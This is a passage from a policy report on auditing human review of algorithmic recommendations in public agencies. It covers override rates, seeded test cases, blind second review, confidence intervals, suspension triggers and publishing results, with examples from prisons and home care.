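The proposed standard also requires a reviewer to examine the facts and give a lawful reason. "I don't trust families like that" would fail even if she meant it. The agency may still reverse a bad decision, retrain her or move her to other work if her reasoning remains poor, but it must assess her reasoning both when she agrees with the algorithm and when she disagrees. A reviewer who never opens a file loses protection whether she agrees or disagrees with the algorithm.

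Prejudice is often invisible in a single case, so the agency should also compare how each reviewer treats similar people from different groups and read the reasons she gave. If she accepts "steady job" as a reason to be lenient with white defendants but not with Black ones, the comparison will show it.

This reply is weakest when a reviewer has few cases, because bias in her overrides is then hard to detect. Suppose she overrides 30 percent of harsh recommendations for white claimants but only 20 percent for Black claimants with similar cases. The agency would need about 290 cases from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A reviewer who sees 100 from each group a year would take almost three years to reach that number, and by then she could have refused relief to dozens of people. Pooling all reviewers' cases can reveal a disparity across the office sooner,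 but it does not identify who is responsible.

Written reasons may not reveal a reviewer's prejudice, because she can find a respectable reason for a decision she made on other grounds, perhaps without realizing it. Cases may also differ in ways that the records do not capture, so comparing decisions across groups can wrongly suggest prejudice or fail to reveal it.

Searching for patterns also requires the agency to keep data on each reviewer's overrides, which a hostile manager could use to punish people. The Right to Override Act's limit on identifiable data reflects that danger. A separate analyst could hold the names and release them only when a pattern justifies reading a reviewer's files. Some prejudiced reviewers will still escape notice. An agency has to weigh that against the errors that go uncorrected when reviewers are afraid to disagree, and both are hard to measure.

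### Questions for an audit

An auditor should talk to staff without their managers present, and include contractors and people who have recently left. Asking them to describe specific events helps, because nearly everyone will agree with the general statement that staff are free to use their judgment.

Questions for staff:

- When did you last disagree with the system, and what happened over the next few weeks?
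- What would you have to do to reject the next recommendation that you would not have to do to accept it?
- Does anyone count how often you disagree? How do you know?
- Have you ever accepted a result you doubted, or changed an answer to get a different one, to avoid trouble?
- If your manager punished you for an override, whom would you tell, and has anyone here done that?
- Has a colleague lost work, shifts or a promotion after disagreeing, and what reason did the agency give?

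Questions for managers, who should bring the documents that support their answers:

- Which figures on agreement appear in your dashboards, appraisal forms and contracts with suppliers?
- When did you last correct someone for accepting a recommendation too quickly?
- What did you ask after the last serious mistake in which a reviewer had followed the system, and what did you ask after the last one in which she had overridden it?
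- How many of the reviewers who disagreed most last year have since left or lost their contracts, compared with the rest?
- Who can reverse a sanction that you impose, and when did that last happen?
- Which change to the system began with a reviewer's objection?

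## Checking that review works and acting on the findings

Interviews and personnel files can show an auditor whether staff feel free to disagree. To find out whether they catch errors, an agency has to test them and keep good records of real cases. It should also decide in advance what it will do if the results are bad.

### Four offices, two override rates

Managers tend to start with the override rate because it is easy to count. Suppose four offices each handle 10,000 recommendations:

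| Office | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | New errors made | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careful reviewers | 400 | 350 | 50 | 4% | 100 |
| Poor tool, passive reviewers | 2,000 | 350 | 50 | 4% | 1,700 |
| Poor tool, careful reviewers | 2,000 | 1,700 | 300 | 20% | 600 |
| Accurate tool, poor judgment | 400 | 200 | 1,800 | 20% | 2,000 |

The two offices with a 4 percent override rate made the same number of good and bad overrides, yet one leaves 17 times as many errors as the other. Of the two offices with a 20 percent rate, one is protecting people from a bad tool's errors, while the other is adding errors to a good tool's decisions.

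A low override rate may also mean that staff were told not to override the software. In Poland's employment offices, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to the software's categories because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS. An override rate from such an office can't be used to judge the software's accuracy.

### The 5–15 percent range in American prisons

American prisons have long had a rule of thumb for override rates. Staff score each prisoner on factors such as the current offense, escape history and age, and the score determines a custody level, from minimum to maximum. *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), a guide for prison agencies, gives a general standard of 5 to 15 percent for discretionary overrides. About half should raise the custody level and half lower it. Austin gave the same range in a June 2003 brief for the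 National Institute of Corrections, part of the US Justice Department.

The reasoning is that no scoring form suits everyone. If staff rarely override it, they may not be using their professional judgment, and some prisoners end up at the wrong level, while misusing overrides undermines the consistency that the form should provide. This is a good argument for watching both extremes, but where Hardyman and Austin set out the range, they give no data or calculation for choosing 5 and 15.

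The right override rate depends on how often the tool is wrong. If only 1 percent of its recommendations are wrong, an office that overrides 5 percent makes at least four mistaken overrides for every justified one. If 30 percent are wrong, a ceiling of 15 percent prevents reviewers from correcting more than half of the errors. The even split between raising and lowering makes sense only if the tool errs equally in both directions. Hardyman and Austin themselves report that agencies worry that forms designed around men's records place women at too high a level. Staff who correct that fault should mostly lower women's levels.

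The range also excludes overrides that agency policy requires. In New Mexico's prisons, Severson, Guerin and colleagues (2024), in *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study*, found overrides in about 45 percent of classification records, but policy had required 93 percent of those overrides. Staff used their own judgment to override the score in only about 3 percent of records, which is below the range's minimum. Someone who compared the 45 percent with the range would wrongly think that staff were ignoring the form.

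Mandatory overrides can make a score almost irrelevant. *Snapshot Analysis of The New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* (Severson, 2024) covers everyone in the state's prisons on one day in February 2024. Among the 688 prisoners whose latest classification was their first, 65 percent scored at the lowest custody level, but only 4 percent were placed there.

A prison agency can reasonably treat a discretionary rate outside 5–15 percent as a reason to read some cases. Neither the guide nor the brief justifies applying that range to benefits or child protection, or to one member of staff.

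### What to record for each case

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, advises organizations to log reviewers' decisions, including overrides and the considerations behind them. A fuller record would contain:

| Item | What to keep | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The tool's version and what the screen showed | Faults that began with an update |
| First view | The reviewer's provisional answer before she saw the recommendation | Whether the recommendation changed her mind |
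| Final decision | The result, who made it, and whether policy required it | Overrides that reflect judgment |
| Direction | Upward or downward, and by how much | A tool that is too harsh or too mild |
| Reason | The decisive fact, including for a sample of agreements | Information that the tool lacks |
| Time spent | Minutes of active work and documents opened | Decisions made without reading the file |
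| Later outcome | Appeals and relevant events within a fixed period | Decisions that turned out badly |

Recorded review time can be misleading, because a file left open over lunch can look like a careful review. Outcome comparisons need the same follow-up period for every case, such as 12 months. Otherwise, older decisions will look worse because there has been more time for something to go wrong.

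Hardyman and Austin advise agencies to compile their baseline figures separately by gender, facility and custody level. A public agency should likewise break its results down by office and by the groups affected, because an overall rate of 10 percent might combine one office at 2 percent with another at 18. It should also track results by months since launch, since a tool's effects can fade, as they did in the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied.

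Rates for small groups call for caution. Three overrides in 12 cases is a rate of 25 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 53 percent. The ban on targets proposed earlier should cover all of these figures.

### Measuring the hit rate with seeded errors

A seeded test case is a case with a known wrong recommendation, placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. The agency can make one from a closed case whose right answer it later established. It removes anything that identifies the person, attaches a wrong recommendation and leaves in the evidence a careful reviewer would need to spot the error.

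Suppose reviewers correct 40 of 100 seeded errors. The estimated hit rate is 40 percent, but another 100 cases would probably give a slightly different result. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of test cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is about 31 to 50 percent. With the same hit rate, the interval depends on the number of seeded errors:

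| Seeded errors | Errors caught | 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 23% to 59% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% |

The formula treats the cases as independent. If five reviewers each handle 20 of the 100 cases and one misses nearly everything, the interval understates the uncertainty about the office as a whole.

To estimate the false-override rate, the agency also needs test cases with correct recommendations. Suppose reviewers wrongly overturn 30 of 1,000 such cases, or 3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 2.1 to 4.3 percent. If 10 percent of the tool's real recommendations are wrong, the earlier test for whether review helps gives a net gain of 130 correct decisions per 10,000. But the 95 percent interval for that gain runs from a loss of about 5 to a gain of about 265, so even with 1,100 test cases the agency cannot quite rule out that review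 achieves nothing.

Gross failure shows up much sooner. If reviewers miss all of the first 20 seeded errors, their true hit rate is very unlikely to be above 17 percent, and the agency can start investigating the cause without waiting for the other 80.

A hit rate applies only to errors like the seeded ones. Reviewers may notice a wrong date of birth every time but never notice that a form omitted a question. The agency should copy the kinds of error it has found in appeals and audits, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. It should also seed both scores that are too high and scores that are too low, and report the hit rate for each separately, because the Allegheny staff who saw faulty scores caught those that were too low more reliably than those that were too high.

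### Placing test cases among real ones

The ICO says organizations can check that reviewers' input is meaningful by running "mystery shopping exercises", which deliberately give reviewers misleading information. Such tests are most realistic, but also most dangerous, when reviewers cannot distinguish them from their ordinary work.

An agency should never attach a false recommendation to a real person's open case. It may intend to reverse the result the same afternoon, but a payment could stop or an investigator could set out before then. Even with invented people or anonymized closed cases, several precautions are necessary:

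- The software prevents a test decision from triggering a letter, payment, visit or official record.
- A named person on duty knows which cases are tests and can withdraw them at once.
- The screen reveals the test before a reviewer contacts anyone outside the office, so that she does not phone a school about an invented child.
- An analyst removes test cases from the agency's statistics and from any data used to train the model.
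- Staff know that tests take place, though not when, and that managers receive results only for the office as a whole.

Test cases also take review time away from real people's cases. At 12 minutes each, 100 seeded errors take 20 hours to review, and 1,000 correct cases would take another 200.

When test cases are mixed in with real reports, a reviewer may mistake a strange but genuine report for a test. At a child protection hotline, that could delay a visit to an injured child. A hotline should therefore test staff in separate sessions, using closed cases. Staff will probably be more careful than usual because they know they are being tested, so their hit rate should be treated as an upper estimate of their usual one.

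### Checking real decisions without seeing the answer

Blind second review avoids most of these dangers because it uses decisions that the office has already made. A second reviewer gets the same file but does not see the recommendation, the first reviewer's decision or her reasons. An analyst then compares the recommendation and the two reviewers' decisions.

Most decisions agree with the tool, so a simple random sample contains few overrides. It is more efficient to sample overrides and agreements separately and then weight the results. Suppose an office made 10,000 decisions, including 670 overrides:

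| | Overrides | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 670 | 9,330 |
| Decisions sampled | 200 | 400 |
| Recommendation was wrong, according to second review | 120 (60%) | 26 (6.5%) |
| Estimated wrong recommendations among all decisions | 402 | 606 |

The tool therefore made about 1,008 errors, and reviewers corrected 402 of them, a hit rate of 40 percent. They also overturned about 268 of the 8,992 correct recommendations, a false-override rate of 3 percent. An analyst who left out the weighting would count 120 overrides among the 146 wrong recommendations in the sample and report a hit rate of 82 percent.

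Most of the uncertainty comes from the 26 errors among the agreements. The share of wrong recommendations there could plausibly be between 4.5 and 9.3 percent, which would put the hit rate between about 32 and 49 percent. Sampling more agreements would reduce this uncertainty more than sampling more overrides.

Second reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly reject 5 percent of the correct recommendations that their colleagues accepted, they will report over 400 missed errors that do not exist, and the estimated hit rate will fall from 40 to about 28 percent. A third person should settle disagreements without knowing who gave which answer.

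The office also needs to know how often two careful people agree. For prison classification, Hardyman and Austin suggest having a second staff member recalculate scores for a random sample. They consider a system reliable if the two agree on each item in at least 80 percent of cases and on the custody level in at least 90 percent. They cite a study of Pennsylvania parole cases in which two people using the same risk instrument agreed on the risk level only 71 percent of the time. When agreement is that low, a different answer from a second reviewer is weak evidence that the first reviewer was wrong.

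### Outcomes that nobody sees

Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. This is an example of the missing-outcome problem, which affects every decision that changes what happens next. If a family has no further trouble after an investigation, the investigation may have helped, or the family may never have needed it.

It also complicates the evidence from New Mexico. Prisoners who scored at the lowest custody level but were moved up because of medical or mental health needs averaged 0.56 recorded incidents of misconduct, compared with 0.94 for those who stayed at the lowest level. This suggests the stricter placement was unnecessary, but Severson and colleagues point out that stricter custody can itself reduce misconduct by limiting prisoners' movements and contacts.

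Better records cannot show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. If a court detains 200 of 1,000 defendants, the number of detainees who would have behaved well could be anything from 0 to 200. Random assignment, as in Dane County, can show whether a score changes the total number of errors, but not which detained defendants would have behaved well.

An agency with a rota like the mid-Atlantic court's can also compare its reviewers. In the simplest version, two judges each see 100 similar defendants:

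| | Stricter judge | More lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 70 | 80 |
| Released and then missed court or were arrested | 10 | 14 |

The lenient judge released ten more people and had four more failures. This suggests that about six in ten of the defendants the judges disagree about would have behaved if released. The estimate assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the stricter one would, which is doubtful if the two judges worry about different things. It also doesn't cover the 20 people both would detain. With only 100 cases each, chance could easily produce the whole difference, so a real comparison needs thousands of cases or many judges.

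A cut-off score offers another comparison. Prisoners who score one point above it closely resemble those who score one point below, but the form assigns them to different custody levels. Severson and colleagues used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study the effect of custody level on misconduct. It estimates the effect only for people near the cut-off, and it works less well when overrides move many of them to another level.

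### When overrides cluster on one disability

Suppose a county uses an algorithm to recommend hours of home care. In six months it makes 6,000 recommendations, and assessors override 480 of them, or 8 percent. They override 60 of the 150 recommendations for applicants with epilepsy, or 40 percent, compared with about 7 percent for everyone else. This difference isn't visible in the overall rate, which doesn't look alarming.

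The assessors' written reasons suggest that the questionnaire misses the need for supervision. It asks whether a person can wash, dress and cook. Many people with epilepsy can do all of these but are not safe alone in a bath or at a stove because they may have a seizure. The assessors had mostly added hours so that someone would be nearby.

The county sends all 150 cases for blind second review, with these results:

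| | Assessor overrode | Assessor accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended hours were wrong | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Recommended hours were right | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The algorithm was wrong for 60 percent of this group. Assessors caught 60 percent of the errors, a good rate, but still left 36 people with the wrong hours. Reviewing only the overrides would have revealed the fault in the questionnaire but not the errors assessors missed.

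The county should add a question about seizures and supervision, then test the new version on the same 150 cases. It should also test a sample of other applicants, because the change might alter their hours by accident. The county should reopen the 36 decisions and look for similar ones from before the six-month period. Until the new version passes the test, assessors should set hours for people with epilepsy without using the algorithm's recommendation.

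A cluster of overrides does not always call for a change to the algorithm. In New Mexico, the largest group of overrides involved medical and mental health needs. Many of these prisoners went to stricter facilities under prison policy because the less strict ones lacked the services they needed, and changing the form's scoring would not supply those services. Severson and colleagues recommend ending these overrides and, where practical, moving such prisoners to another facility at the same custody level or offering more services at the lower levels.

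Some prison agencies used overrides to compensate for forms that rated women too high. Hardyman and Austin accept this only as a short-term measure and recommend separate instruments tested on women. If the second reviewers in the home care example had mostly agreed with the algorithm, the assessors would have been at fault, and the county should have examined their training and possible prejudice instead.

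### Who acts, and when use stops

Someone has to read the reasons regularly. This could be a small group that meets every month, made up of an analyst, an experienced reviewer from another office, someone who can change the tool, and a representative of the people it affects. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want those who oversee a system to have actual power to modify, suspend or end its use. The group should hold that power itself, because a department head whose budget depends on the tool has a reason to wait for more evidence.

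The agency should agree on its triggers before launch. The numbers below are only an illustration, and a tool that can cause serious harm needs stricter ones:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One group has at least 20 overrides and twice the override rate of other cases | Read the reasons and start a blind second review |
| Second review finds a shared fault in the tool | Correct the tool, test it on old cases and reopen the affected decisions |
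| The fault can cause serious harm, and reviewers miss many of the errors | Suspend recommendations for that group |
| Live scores differ from recalculated ones for many cases, or too many errors remain after review | Suspend recommendations for everyone |

In the home care example, the county would have reached the first trigger after about two months. Without a fixed trigger, managers can easily leave the fault unfixed because assessors seem to be handling it. The EDPS warns that relying on people to catch errors can discourage proper testing and delay improvements.

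Suspension is realistic only if staff know how to decide without the tool. About six applicants a week have epilepsy, so assessors could easily set those applicants' hours by hand. Doing the same for all 230 weekly applicants would require extra staff or simpler temporary rules, which the county should arrange in advance.

Hardyman and Austin would like software to alert managers when a measure falls below its minimum, but they note that few prison systems can do this. They also recommend formally revalidating a classification system every three to five years. New Mexico had not validated its forms between their introduction in 2003 and the study by Severson and colleagues.

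### Using appeals and publishing results

When an appeals office reverses a decision, it should send the group the tool's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the reason for the reversal. If the person supplied new evidence, the recommendation and the reviewer's decision may both have been reasonable given the information available. If the evidence was already in the file, the group should find out why the reviewer missed it and look for other people whose evidence was also missed.

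Suppose nine of the 36 people with epilepsy whom the assessors missed had already won appeals. If the county had corrected only those nine decisions, the other 27 would still have the wrong hours. Appeals should therefore count toward the triggers. Several reversals for the same reason justify a second review even if assessors have never overridden the tool on that point.

The agency should publish at least these results, on fixed dates so that it cannot hold back bad ones:

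- the override rate, with its denominator, the direction of the overrides, and separate figures for those that policy required;
- the hit rate and false-override rate, with their intervals and the method used;
- results by office and affected group, leaving out groups so small that readers could identify someone;
- the number of appeals, how many succeeded and why;
- every correction or suspension, what prompted it, and how many past decisions the agency reopened.

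The agency should publish enough for outside experts and disability groups to check its conclusions, but not reviewers' names or the content of test cases that it plans to use again. If the county had published only its 8 percent override rate, an epilepsy charity could not have noticed that something was wrong.
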